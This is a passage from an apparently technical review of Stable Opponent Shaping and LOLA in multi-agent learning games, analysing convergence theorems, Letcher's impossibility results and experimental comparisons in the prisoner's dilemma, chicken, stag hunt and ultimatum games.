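SOS converges in this game anyway, as a direct calculation shows. Let s be the total force and e = s − 1 the distance from the line, negative when the riders are below it. With α = 0.1, one SOS step changes e to

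0.68e + 0.08p(1 + e)

With a = b = 0.5, the two criteria give these values of p:

| Total force s | p | New e divided by old e |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 1 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 1.177 to 2 | 2(s − 1)/s | 0.84 |
| 0.823 to 1.177 | 8(s − 1)² | 0.59 to 0.81 |
| Below 0.823 | 1 | 0.31 to 0.76 |

The ratio always lies between 0.31 and 0.84, so the riders never cross the line, and their distance from it shrinks by at least 16% at each step. They therefore converge from every starting point, a stronger result than the theorem would have given. Their final position on the line depends on where they started. Riders who start at (0.9, 0.5), for instance, end at (0.7, 0.3).

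The paper's other two experiments also fall outside the theorem. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a squashing function turns parameters into probabilities and reaches 0 and 1 only at infinity. Pure tit-for-tat needs probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, so the players' parameters can't converge to a finite point that represents it.

The generative adversarial networks in the experiment use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change the network's output. Fixed points therefore come in continuous families, as in the tandem game, and H is singular at each of them. The kink in a ReLU also breaks the assumption that losses have continuous third derivatives, which the proofs need because the update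 already contains second derivatives. This matters less because a local theorem only needs smooth losses near the fixed point.

### Noisy gradients and mixed company

All three proofs assume that players know their gradients exactly. In practice, reinforcement learners estimate them from sampled play, and an estimate of ξ is rarely zero even at a fixed point.

Suppose two tandem riders are on the line s = 1, with α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. Each estimates their own gradient with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, and they know everything else exactly. The estimated ‖ξ‖² and p then both average 0.02 instead of 0. Shaping always pushes these riders to pedal harder, so the errors don't cancel out, and their total settles about 0.5% above 1 on average. With the same errors, the totals for LookAhead riders would scatter evenly around 1.

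That bias is small, but it grows with the noise. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the errors alone put ‖ξ‖ above b on about a quarter of steps at the line. On those steps the norm criterion stops limiting p, which leaves only the alignment criterion, and that depends on the same noisy estimates. This is more likely in large networks because ‖ξ‖ combines the errors in all parameters. For example, a thousand parameters with errors of 0.02 each give a norm of about 0.63.

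The proofs also assume that every player runs SOS. If players mix naive learning, LookAhead and SOS, the points where ξ is zero are still fixed points, because all three rules stay there, but the players may not converge. In matching pennies with α = 0.1, for example, if player 1 uses LookAhead, player 2 is naive, and they start at (1, 0), they circle the solution forever at a distance between 0.976 and 1.026.

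If player 1 switches to SOS with b = 0.5 while player 2 stays naive, full shaping brings the pair from a distance of 1 to 0.5 in about 140 steps. The norm criterion then cuts p to the squared distance, and progress almost stops. Getting from 0.5 to 0.1 takes about 9,600 steps, compared with fewer than 300 when both players use SOS. Shaping helps the players converge in this game, but SOS weakens it within a distance of 0.5, where player 1 still needs it to make fast progress.

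A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no convergence theorem for opponent shaping with noisy gradients, which is weak evidence that none exists. The search did not cover mixed learning rules.

Recent work has focused more on making shaping practical at scale. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which adds a bonus to the value a player assigns to each action. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the player's average choice. The bonus is the other player's advantage from the action, multiplied by a discounted sum of the player's own past advantages. When that sum is positive, the bonus encourages the player to act in ways that benefit the other.

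The method works with sampled play, more than two players and partial observation of the environment. According to the paper, Duque and colleagues proved in 2025 that this formula is equivalent to a form of opponent shaping. Such a proof justifies the direction of each update but doesn't show that repeated updates converge.

### A game with nowhere good to stop

A stronger theorem would guarantee that SOS converges from any starting point when every player uses it with exact gradients. Gradient descent on a single loss has such a guarantee if the step size is small enough and the loss meets two mild conditions. The loss must be *coercive*, meaning that it goes to infinity whenever the parameters do, and it must either have isolated critical points or be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Gradient descent then converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero.

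Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, showed that no sensible algorithm can offer the same for games. His counterexample has two players with one parameter each:

L¹ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + R
L² = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − R

where R = ¼[y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²)].

The highest-power terms make both losses coercive. The terms −x²/2 and −y²/2 put each player at a local maximum of their own loss at the origin, so each can lower that loss by moving their own parameter in either direction. The terms xy and −xy give the players opposite incentives around the origin, so it is the only point where both gradients vanish, and therefore the only fixed point. There, H has rows (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). This matrix is negative definite (vᵀHv is negative for every nonzero v), and Letcher calls such a point a *strict maximum*.

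An algorithm can do only four things in this game:

- diverge, which makes both losses infinite
- converge to the strict maximum
- converge to a point where some player's gradient isn't zero
- stay within a bounded region without converging, which Letcher calls cycling

He calls an algorithm *reasonable* if it stops only at fixed points and almost never converges to a strict maximum. In this game, a reasonable algorithm must either diverge or cycle. A better rule for p couldn't prevent this, because the game has no satisfactory point to converge to.

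The theorems about SOS imply that, with a small step size, it can converge here only to the origin. The origin is a strict saddle, and SOS almost never converges to a strict saddle from a random start near it. In 1,000 runs at α = 0.01, SOS and the other methods that Letcher tested cycled every time.

He doesn't prove that the players must cycle in that game, but he proves it for a second game, with L¹ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 and L² = −L¹. For small enough α, SOS players almost surely keep moving within a bounded region. The proof assumes that the SOS update is smooth, but p jumps where ‖ξ‖ = b. Applying the argument separately on each side of the jump easily fixes this.

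The formulas also show that, when steps are very small, the players' distance from the origin grows whenever it is below 1 and shrinks whenever it is above √2, so they end up circling in the ring between. On this ring ‖ξ‖ is at least 0.7, so if b = 0.5, the norm criterion never reduces p. The alignment criterion doesn't either, because shaping and LookAhead agree. SOS players therefore keep circling as full LOLA players. The norm criterion relies on players eventually coming close to a fixed point, which never happens here.

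Players may not reach a good solution even when one exists. Letcher alters the first game inside a small disc around the origin so that the origin becomes a strict minimum and remains the only fixed point. H is positive definite there, and therefore invertible, so SOS's local convergence theorem applies. But the game is unchanged outside the disc, and players who start there still almost always miss the origin. Shrinking the disc brings a reasonable algorithm's chance of failure arbitrarily close to 100%.

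In his plotted example, the disc has radius 0.01 and the players' starting parameters come from a standard normal distribution, so only about one start in 20,000 lands inside the disc. A local convergence theorem may therefore apply to almost none of the runs a practitioner would perform.

The same games show that we can't always monitor training with a quantity that falls at every step. With a single loss and a small enough step size, the loss falls at every step until gradient descent stops. Letcher proves that no continuous quantity does this for a reasonable algorithm that stays bounded in either game, if each of its steps is a continuous function of the current parameters. The result doesn't strictly cover SOS, because its p can jump. But SOS players can still circle forever in these games, so ‖ξ‖ can't be relied on to shrink.

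Letcher built these games to make convergence fail, and he leaves open whether anything similar happens in generative adversarial networks or large multi-agent systems. He also suggests that cycling may be the least bad outcome when a game has no good point to settle at.

### How stable was SOS in a larger system?

The Gaussian mixture experiment is the closest to a practical application. Letcher and colleagues trained a generator to produce points from a distribution of several Gaussian clusters, while a discriminator learned to tell those points from real ones. Each network had six hidden layers of 384 units. The task, which they took from Balduzzi and colleagues, tests for the common failures of *mode collapse*, where the generator covers only some of the clusters, and *mode hopping*, where it jumps between them.

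They compared SOS with naive learning, LookAhead, LOLA, Symplectic Gradient Adjustment and Consensus Optimisation, in which each player also lowers a shared penalty on the size of ξ. They tuned each method's step size by its results at iteration 8,000. Every 2,000 iterations up to that point, they used 25,600 samples to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the generator's distribution to the true one. The divergence is zero when the distributions match and rises as they grow more different.

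Naive learning failed through mode collapse and mode hopping, while LOLA, SOS and the other two adjusted methods covered all the clusters. LOLA had a better KL divergence at first, and SOS and Consensus Optimisation were slightly ahead after 6,000 to 8,000 iterations. Letcher and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling may account for the difference.

KL divergence in this direction is also a lenient test of mode collapse. It penalises a generator for producing points where there should be few, but only mildly for missing a cluster. A generator that perfectly reproduced half of a set of equal, well-separated clusters and produced no points in the rest would score only ln 2, about 0.69. The plots of the generated points are better evidence that SOS covered every cluster.

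The evidence for the claim about long-run stability is that LOLA often drifted away from the correct distribution after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations, while SOS did not. Letcher and colleagues tentatively attribute the difference to SOS's two criteria for p. But they had chosen step sizes for good results at iteration 8,000, just before the drift began, so LOLA's step size may have been too large for longer training.

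It is also unclear whether the norm criterion ever took effect. With b = 0.1 and over 700,000 weights in each network, ‖ξ‖ falls below b only when a typical entry of the gradient is smaller than about 0.00008. Letcher and colleagues plot ‖ξ‖ for 12,000 iterations and read the curve for SOS as a sign of fairly rapid convergence. The plot includes LookAhead and naive learning but omits LOLA for legibility, so it can't show whether LOLA's gradients grew again as LOLA drifted.

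## How much of LOLA's cooperation does SOS keep?

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of SOS players cooperate about as well as pairs of LOLA players. Letcher and colleagues trained pairs of learners in 300 runs on exact losses, with α = 1, γ = 0.96, a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. They drew each player's five initial parameters from a normal distribution with unit variance, centred on a 50% chance of cooperating.

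Pairs of SOS players and pairs of LOLA players mostly learned tit-for-tat, with losses near 1 per round. Naive and LookAhead players mostly defected, as did players using Consensus Optimisation and Symplectic Gradient Adjustment (SGA), which aim for stability and don't try to influence their opponents.

The paper shows these results only as plots, but Letcher's thesis gives numbers for 300 runs of 500 steps at the same settings. The thesis also covers an iterated stag hunt, in which two hunters get 2 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes for a hare always gets 1, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Losses are the negatives of these payoffs, so the best possible loss is −2.

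| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma: mean loss | Responses matching tit-for-tat | Stag hunt: mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 1.06 | 78.9% | −1.90 |
| LOLA | 1.09 | 80.3% | −1.89 |
| SGA | 1.77 | 34.9% | −1.61 |
| LookAhead | 1.93 | 24.2% | −1.58 |
| Naive | 2.00 | 20.3% | −1.63 |

SOS's small lead over LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma is probably due to chance. The gap of 0.03 is about 1.7 standard errors, given standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.23 over 300 runs. Foerster and colleagues had earlier measured 1.06 for LOLA, the same as SOS here. If every run had ended in full cooperation or full defection, the means would correspond to about 18 defecting runs out of 300 for SOS, 27 for LOLA and 279 for LookAhead.

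The tit-for-tat column gives the percentage of individual responses that match tit-for-tat, not the percentage of runs. A player who always defects scores 20%, because tit-for-tat also defects after mutual defection. Letcher therefore overstates the result in saying that SOS and LOLA converge to tit-for-tat with 80% probability. But if both players start by cooperating and keep cooperating, they rarely reach the other outcomes, so failing to match tit-for-tat there barely affects their losses.

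### Why SOS players learn to reciprocate

The first learning step already shows most of what happens. The figures here are calculated from the update formulas for two players who start with exactly even odds of cooperating after every outcome.

At that point neither player reacts to the other. Each cooperative move leaves a player one year worse off and brings no benefit in return, so a naive learner lowers its probability of cooperating everywhere. Its gradient is 1.5 for each of the four responses and 0.25 for the opening move.

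The shaping term is 4.35 for the two responses to cooperation and −4.35 for the two responses to defection. A player who rewards cooperation and punishes defection gives the other a reason to cooperate, and each move the other switches to cooperation saves the player two years. With α = 1, one step takes the probabilities of cooperating from 0.5 to these values:

| Rule | Opening move | After the other cooperates | After the other defects |
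|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| LookAhead | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| LOLA and SOS | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

A single LOLA step produces almost perfect reciprocity, and SOS takes exactly the same step. LookAhead and shaping push in opposite directions after the other player cooperates, but both push toward defecting after a defection, where LookAhead pushes much harder. The inner product in the alignment criterion is therefore positive and p₁ = 1. The norm of ξ is about 4.3, above any permitted value of b, so p₂ = 1 too.

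The step also changes the effect of cooperating in the opening round, which used to raise a player's total loss by 1 but now lowers it by about 7.7 because the other player reciprocates. Each player's own gradient now favours cooperating, and that term alone would raise the probability of cooperating in the opening round from 0.44 to about 0.84 on the next step.

Shaping is thus needed mainly to establish reciprocity, after which ordinary self-interest favours cooperation. This helps to explain how SOS can stop shaping and still cooperate. In Letcher's plots of training in the prisoner's dilemma, the average p fell to zero while the losses stayed low. But real runs start at random points around even odds of cooperating, and some of these are less favourable.

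### Cooperation needs a large look-ahead rate

The same calculation gives a different result when the look-ahead rate α is small. At α = 0.1, LOLA's first step lowers the probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates from 0.5 to about 0.48. From this starting point, LOLA begins to reward cooperation only if α is above about 0.28. Below that, the corrections are too weak to outweigh the player's own gradient. Later steps could still lead to reciprocity, but experiments suggest they don't if the rate is low enough. Willi and colleagues compared LOLA, higher-order LOLA, SOS, COLA and Competitive Gradient Descent in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and all five ended in mutual defection at low look-ahead rates.

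But the convergence theorems need small steps. Letcher's optimistic estimate of a safe step size was only about 0.1. His players also minimised their total discounted loss, which is 25 times the per-round loss, so a step of α = 1 on the total has the same effect as α = 25 on the per-round loss.

The theorem doesn't cover a player that keeps a high look-ahead rate η and shrinks only its actual steps. The eigenvalues of (I − ηH_o)H must still have positive real parts, and the proof guarantees this only when η is small.

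The theorems don't cover the outcome of this game at any step size, because always defecting and tit-for-tat both require infinite parameters. The experiment is good evidence that SOS players cooperate, but it provides little evidence about the convergence guarantee.

### What b has to do with it

Letcher and colleagues kept b at 0.1 to steer SOS away from poor stable fixed points. Letcher states more explicitly in his thesis that the results in games like the prisoner's dilemma depended on b being small enough, and that a mattered less. He gives no results for other values of b, so the size of the effect is unknown.

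The squashing function that turns parameters into probabilities flattens out as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so every gradient in that region shrinks. Suppose both players cooperate with the same small probability q after every outcome. For small q, ‖ξ‖ is about 34q. With b = 0.1, SOS keeps p₂ at 1 until q has fallen to about 0.3%. With b = 0.5, the norm criterion takes effect at about 1.5%, and with b = 0.9 at about 2.9%. A larger b therefore weakens shaping earlier as players move toward defection, when shaping might still have brought them back to cooperation.

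The criterion can't distinguish a good outcome from a bad one, because a small ‖ξ‖ in this game can simply mean that the players have become very predictable. In this example, ‖ξ‖ is the same whether both players, regardless of what the other did, cooperate 0.3% of the time or 99.7% of the time. Unconditional cooperation isn't even an equilibrium, since either player could gain by defecting.

Part of SOS's cooperation therefore comes from a value of b that delays its safeguard. This choice is legitimate because the local theorems hold for any b between 0 and 1. But someone using SOS on a new game would have to choose b without knowing how large the gradients are near the game's good and bad solutions.

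### The thesis's other games

In the stag hunt, SOS again matches LOLA, but the other rules do much better than in the prisoner's dilemma. If each run had ended in one of the two pure equilibria, the mean losses would imply that about 90% of SOS pairs hunted the stag, compared with 63% of naive pairs and 58% of LookAhead pairs. The players' parameters were noisier, and only 62.9% of SOS players' responses were to hunt the stag, compared with 53.2% for naive learners. Letcher points out that players can do as well with tit-for-tat as by always hunting the stag, and SOS and LOLA players reached tit-for-tat more often.

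Players can't cooperate in iterated matching pennies, but the results are informative about the step size. With α = 1, every SOS pair reached the equilibrium, as LOLA pairs did, while a few LookAhead pairs failed to. SOS and LookAhead are almost identical near the equilibrium, so α = 1 must have been small enough for both to converge from there. LookAhead's failures presumably began further away, where SOS players were still shaping each other's learning.

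Letcher wanted one example in which SOS beats both LOLA and the stable rules, so he built the dual game. It is the sum of two games, and each player controls one parameter in each. The logistic game has two stable fixed points, near (5, 5) and (−5, −5), and the first gives lower losses. The other is the humility game, the rescaled version of the tandem game, with its losses divided by five.

| Rule | Reached the better logistic point | Reached the humility game's stable line | Mean loss |
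|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 99.8% | 100% | −3.85 |
| LOLA | 99.9% | 0% | 0.59 |
| LookAhead | 50.3% | 100% | −1.90 |
| Naive | 49.3% | 100% | −1.89 |
| SGA | 47.7% | 100% | −1.79 |

LOLA reaches the better logistic point as reliably as SOS but has the highest loss, entirely because of its arrogance in the humility half of the game. With α = 1 and the losses divided by five, the LOLA formula gives humility parameters that sum to 13.3 instead of 10. (Letcher's text gives about 11, which doesn't fit this step size.) This adds 4.44 to the loss, exactly the gap between LOLA and SOS in the table.

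This is the only one of Letcher's experiments in which SOS clearly outperforms every alternative, and he acknowledges that it is artificial. The two halves share no parameters, so only the choice of p connects them, and a player never has to give up anything in one half to do well in the other.

### Players who can predict each other

Hutter tested both rules in a different setting. His game lasts a single round, but each player can predict how the other will act against it and respond to that prediction. To prevent an endless chain of predictions, there must be at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that each player acts without predicting. A player's policy consists of four probabilities: how often it predicts, how often it cooperates when it doesn't predict, how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperates after predicting defection.

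His SOS differs slightly from the original algorithm. Each player computes its own p, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and uses the exact shifted loss instead of the Taylor expansion. He also separated the look-ahead rate from the step size, which he fixed at 1. He ran each pairing 100 times for 1,000 steps.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 30 and mutual defection gives each 10. If only one player defects, the defector gets 40 and the other gets 0. At low look-ahead rates, LOLA players defected. At a rate of about 3 they almost always cooperated, and at much higher rates cooperation was less reliable but still the most common outcome. Hutter reports essentially the same pattern for two SOS players, and for a LOLA player facing an SOS player.

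The one hint of a difference is at a look-ahead rate of 1, where the average final payoff was 28.80 for LOLA pairs and 26.98 for SOS pairs. Hutter's error bars, which are two standard errors, are 0.76 and 1.46, so the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. That is weak evidence when there are so many comparisons.

At a rate of 1, the payoffs of both LOLA and SOS pairs were still fluctuating noticeably after 200 steps, which Hutter took as a sign that the players were still trying to exploit each other. He also started naive learners close to a reciprocating policy. They cooperated at first, but their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps, while LOLA players that started from the same place kept cooperating for all 1,000. Turning shaping off too early could therefore undermine cooperation in this version of the game, even though cooperation seems to survive without shaping in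 the iterated version.

### Chicken

The prisoner's dilemma is an easy test for opponent shaping, because each player wants the other to cooperate and both benefit from reciprocity. In chicken, each driver would rather be the one who goes straight. Hutter kept the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, except that each driver gets −30 if neither swerves.

Naive drivers end up with one swerving and the other going straight, for an average payoff of 20. Two LOLA drivers did better at some intermediate look-ahead rates, where both swerving became the most likely outcome. Two SOS drivers did not differ significantly from the naive result at any rate. In this game, SOS appears to lose some of LOLA's cooperation, but the average payoffs are too noisy to confirm it. At a rate of 1, LOLA averaged 22.50 and SOS 21.40, with error bars of more than 3.5.

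One SOS driver can still force another to swerve. When one used a rate of 1 and the other a rate of 3, the driver with the lower rate averaged a payoff of exactly 0, so it swerved while the other went straight in essentially every run. The driver with the higher rate had learned to go straight whatever the other did, so the other could do no better than swerve. The same mismatch did no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where the player with a rate of 1 averaged 29.53.

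The original, first-order form of SOS did much worse. At high look-ahead rates, both SOS drivers went straight and crashed, as LOLA drivers did. This is a clear case of the arrogance that SOS was designed to prevent. Willi and colleagues found the same result in their own version of chicken.

Hutter traces the failure to the alignment criterion, which compares SOS with LookAhead rather than with naive learning. LookAhead can itself move players in the wrong direction, as in a single round of his game of chicken where there are no predictions of the other's move and each driver swerves only 5% of the time. Naive learning would make both swerve more. A LookAhead driver expects the other to start swerving, which makes going straight more attractive. In the first-order version, the driver therefore learns to swerve less once the look-ahead rate exceeds about 11. The criterion then requires SOS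 to agree with LookAhead, so both drivers remain likely to go straight and crash.

The explanation shows why SOS offers no protection, but not why only the first-order drivers crashed in Hutter's experiments. At a rate of 30, the exact version of LookAhead also points towards going straight in this example.

When Hutter had the players repeat chicken with γ = 0.99 and remember the last round, mutual swerving was more common than in the single-round game over a wide range of look-ahead rates.

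### Threats that SOS won't make

The ultimatum game shows more directly what the alignment criterion rules out. A proposer can split $10 evenly or keep $8 and offer $2. The responder always accepts the even split but may reject the unfair one, in which case neither gets anything. Rejecting costs the responder $2 now, but it may teach the proposer to offer the even split.

Suppose the proposer is fair half the time, the responder accepts half of the unfair offers, and the look-ahead rate is 1. Measured in rewards, the responder's own gradient is 0.25 in favour of accepting more often. Anticipation subtracts 0.03 and shaping subtracts 0.5, so a LOLA responder has a gradient of −0.28 and becomes more willing to reject. If an SOS responder computes its own p with a = 0.5, the alignment criterion sets p to about 0.22, which leaves a gradient of 0.11 and makes the responder more willing to accept.

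The responder has only one parameter, so an update can only raise or lower it, and SOS must move it in the same direction as LookAhead. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has five parameters, and shaping can reverse the direction in which some of them move as long as the update as a whole agrees with LookAhead. In the example from even odds, the changes that punish defection made the whole update agree with LookAhead, which allowed it to include changes that reward cooperation too.

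In Hutter's gradient plots, SOS responders always moved towards accepting unfair offers, much like naive ones, whereas LOLA responders moved towards rejecting them in part of the parameter space. LOLA still wasn't reliably fair. When Willi and colleagues compared LOLA and SOS with COLA at a high look-ahead rate, only COLA consistently found the even split.

### A wider comparison

Qiao and colleagues used SOS as a baseline for their preference-based method and ran each rule 100 times in six games. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, SOS and LOLA both reached a loss of 1.00, while Competitive Gradient Descent ended at 2.00. In the ultimatum game, SOS and LOLA both settled near a 7–3 split, with SOS slightly fairer in one set of runs and LOLA in the other.

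The step size used for these results is unclear. Qiao and colleagues give α = 0.1 as an example, but LOLA's tandem losses should average about 0.44 at that value, and theirs were about 1.3. They probably used larger steps in at least some games, which would also be consistent with the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Their stag hunt gave a less encouraging result than Letcher's. SOS, LOLA and Competitive Gradient Descent all finished with a loss of −0.90, close to that of two hare hunters, whereas two stag hunters would reach the better loss of −4. The payoffs explain much of this, since a player who hunts the stag alone has a loss of 10. In a single round, hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the other player does so more than 92% of the time. In Letcher's version the single-round threshold is 50%, and his hunters could also respond to each other's earlier choices. Shaping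 evidently doesn't always lead players to the better equilibrium.

The preference-based method did reach the good outcome in this stag hunt, with a loss of −3.99. But its players add a multiple of the other's loss to their own, and here the learned multiple was above 9, so they were no longer selfish. LOLA's result in the prisoner's dilemma was interesting because selfish players learned to cooperate to lower their own losses.

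Qiao and colleagues also generated random two-player games with whole-number payoffs between −7 and 7. Across 5,000 of them, the players' combined loss averaged −2.58 for SOS, −2.59 for LOLA and −2.57 for Competitive Gradient Descent. The best possible average was −3.50. SOS and LOLA again did about equally well, but so did Competitive Gradient Descent, which always defected in the prisoner's dilemma. Players evidently have little to gain from shaping each other in such games, so a tie is weak evidence of how much of LOLA's cooperation SOS keeps.

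In the experiments by Letcher, Hutter, and Qiao and colleagues, the players had exact losses and derivatives in small games. Garcia Segura and colleagues count SOS among the refinements that do not remove LOLA's main limitations, including its reliance on higher-order derivatives, which are very noisy when players estimate them from sampled play. Letcher had hoped to move on to deep reinforcement learning, where players would have to use such estimates. Cooperation there would be a harder test than in these small games, because SOS needs the noisy derivatives twice, once to shape the other player and once to decide how strongly to do so.

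## When does holding to the game's fixed points cost the players?

SOS players can settle only at a fixed point of the game, which protected them in the tandem game. In a variant of matching pennies from Letcher's thesis, the same guarantee costs them something:

L¹ = xy − y
L² = −xy + x

The added terms, −y and x, depend only on the other player's parameter, so ξ and H are the same as in matching pennies. The only fixed point is the origin, which is stable and gives both players zero loss.

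LOLA players don't stay there. Near the origin, player 1's loss falls when y rises, and a naive player 2 raises y when x is positive, so player 1 raises x. Player 2's loss falls when x falls, and a naive player 1 lowers x when y is positive, so player 2 raises y. They come to rest where both LOLA gradients are zero:

y + 2αx − α = 0
−x + 2αy − α = 0

The solution is x = −α(1 − 2α)/(1 + 4α²) and y = α(1 + 2α)/(1 + 4α²). The thesis has 2α in place of α(1 + 2α), apparently a slip, but it correctly concludes that both players do better than at the origin whenever α is below 1/2.

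| α | x at rest | y at rest | Player 1's loss | Player 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.010 | 0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | −0.077 | 0.115 | −0.124 | −0.068 |
| 0.2 | −0.103 | 0.241 | −0.266 | −0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.049 | 0.541 | −0.514 | 0.023 |

Player 2 gains only after an initial loss. At α = 0.1, the first step from the origin takes the players to (0.01, 0.01), which helps player 1 and hurts player 2. Player 2's loss rises to about 0.04 by the eighth step and drops below zero only at the eighteenth, after which both players' losses stay negative.

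SOS players can't keep this gain. With α = 0.1 and b = 0.5, they spiral back to the origin even if they start at LOLA's resting point, because ‖ξ‖ is only 0.14 there and the norm criterion cuts shaping to at most 2% of its full strength.

LOLA achieves only a small part of the possible reduction in losses, though. At (−10, 0.5), for instance, the losses are −5.5 and −5, and both keep falling as x decreases.

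### Why leaving helps in one game and hurts in another

Two games that differ only in the sign of the xy term show what decides whether players lose by holding to the fixed points. In the first, L¹ = x² − xy − y and L² = y² − xy − x. In the second, the xy term is positive in both losses. Both games have a stable fixed point at the origin, where the losses are zero, and near it each player's loss falls when the other's parameter rises.

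In the first game, a naive player raises its parameter when the other does. A LOLA player therefore raises its own parameter to bring the other's up, and this also helps the other player. The two settle at x = y = α, where each has a loss of −α.

In the second game, a naive player lowers its parameter when the other player raises its own, so a LOLA player lowers its parameter to raise the other's. This hurts the other player. At α = 0.1, the players' parameters settle at about −0.038 each, with losses of 0.041.

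Economists call the first kind of interaction *strategic complements* and the second *strategic substitutes*. For symmetric games with one parameter per player, the LOLA formula gives a general result. At a symmetric stable fixed point, let a be the derivative of a player's own gradient in its own parameter, b the derivative of that gradient in the other's parameter, and g the slope of its loss in the other's parameter. If α is small and a + b is positive, leaving the fixed point changes each loss by about

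αg²b/(a + b)

The change harms the players when b is positive and helps them when b is negative. In the tandem game, a, b and g all equal 2, which gives the extra loss of about 2α found earlier. SOS avoids the harm in games of substitutes but misses the gain in games of complements.

### A stable point that both players would gladly leave

A stable fixed point can still be a poor outcome for the players. Letcher's example is L¹ = 2x² + 3xy and L² = 2y² + 3xy. At the origin, H has rows (4, 3) and (3, 4), so its eigenvalues are 7 and 1. The origin is therefore stable and H is invertible, so the convergence theorems for LookAhead and SOS apply. But at (t, −t) both losses are −t² (the thesis prints half that), so the players could lower their losses without limit by moving in opposite directions.

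Naive learners move towards the origin instead. Suppose they are at (1, −1), where each has a loss of −1, and α = 0.1. Player 1 can lower its loss to −1.08 by reducing x to 0.9 if y stays at −1. Player 2 likewise raises y to −0.9, so they move to (0.9, −0.9), where each has a loss of −0.81. Each step towards the origin makes sense for each player individually but leaves both worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

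LOLA players who start exactly at the origin stay there, because χ is zero there. If they start nearby and α is below 1/6, they return to the origin. If α is between 1/6 and 7/30, shaping outweighs the other two terms along the line x = −y, and the players move apart. At α = 0.2, for example, each LOLA step increases x − y by 4% and shrinks x + y by 20%, so both losses eventually fall without limit from almost any starting point.

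SOS players on the line x = −y return to the origin at the same α. Shaping points away from the origin and LookAhead points towards it, so the alignment criterion limits shaping enough to keep the players moving inwards. With a = 0.5, each step brings them at least 16% closer to the origin. The criterion therefore prevents the players from lowering their losses together in this game, although it prevented LOLA's overshoot in the tandem game.

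### Strong Nash equilibrium

Letcher proposed a stricter solution concept that rules out such points. A local *strong Nash equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium with no nearby point at which every player has a strictly lower loss. His definition covers moves by one player alone or by all players together. The usual definition in game theory also covers moves by smaller groups, so the two differ only in games with three or more players.

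In the prisoner's dilemma, the concept of a strong Nash equilibrium correctly excludes always defecting, because if both players begin to cooperate with a small probability q, each one's loss per round falls from 2 to 2 − q. It correctly includes tit-for-tat, because mutual cooperation gives the lowest possible total loss, so no joint change can help both players.

However, a learning rule that uses only ξ and its derivatives can't be designed to target strong Nash equilibria. The origin is a strong Nash equilibrium in ordinary matching pennies, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, but not in the variant with the added terms −y and x. Since ξ and all its derivatives are identical in the two games, such a rule takes the same path in both and must stop at both origins or at neither. The definition of a stable fixed point also depends only on ξ and H, so it can't distinguish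 the two origins either.

To tell the games apart, a player needs to know how the other's parameters affect its own loss. For player 1, this is the gradient ∇₂L¹, which appears in LOLA's shaping term. At a fixed point of a two-player game, a small change in a player's own parameters has almost no effect on its own loss. So if ∇₂L¹ and ∇₁L² are both nonzero, each player can take a small step that lowers the other's loss and barely changes its own. Both players gain if they take these steps together, so the point isn't a strong Nash equilibrium.

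This partly justifies LOLA's departures from fixed points. If both players' entries of χ are nonzero at a fixed point, some joint move would help both players. But LOLA's update may not produce that move, and in the tandem game it moves the players in the opposite direction.

By the same argument, a strong Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, away from the edges of the parameter range, must have ∇₂L¹ or ∇₁L² equal to zero in addition to ξ = 0. Fixed points of constant-sum and fully cooperative games satisfy this automatically, but those of other games usually don't. The tandem game has no strong Nash equilibrium. Letcher called the concept ideal but elusive, and left to future work an algorithm that provably converges to strong Nash equilibria. Such an algorithm would also need to behave sensibly in games that have none.

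### When the better outcome is itself a fixed point

Shaping can also help players choose between fixed points. Letcher's logistic game, which later became half of his dual game, tests this on its own. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters finite, its losses are

L¹ = 4σ(x)(1 − 2σ(y))
L² = 4σ(y)(1 − 2σ(x))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each player wants a high parameter if the other's is positive and a low one if it is negative. Two stable fixed points result, near (5.03, 5.03) with losses of −3.86 and near (−5.03, −5.03) with losses of 0.09. The origin is also a fixed point, which Letcher overlooked, but it is a strict saddle.

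He ran each rule 300 times for 100 steps at α = 1, with both parameters starting at random between −0.5 and 0.5:

| Rule | Reached the better point | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | 100% | −3.86 |
| Consensus Optimisation | 54.3% | −2.06 |
| Symplectic Gradient Adjustment | 49.7% | −1.87 |
| Naive | 48.7% | −1.83 |

Near the origin, naive learners move towards the better point if x + y is positive and towards the worse one if it is negative, so about half of the runs end at each. LOLA's shaping term pushes both parameters upwards, because each player gains when the other's parameter rises. Many runs that start with x + y negative therefore still reach the better point.

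The 100% is partly due to the range of starting points. When both players start with the same parameter, the boundary between the two outcomes under the LOLA formula is at about −0.48. Random starts between −0.5 and 0.5 almost never fall beyond it. Letcher notes that LOLA players who both start at −1 still reach the worse point.

SOS can keep this kind of benefit, as it did in the dual game, because the better outcome is a stable fixed point, as is reciprocity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Players miss out on a gain under SOS when they could do better only by settling at a point that isn't a fixed point.

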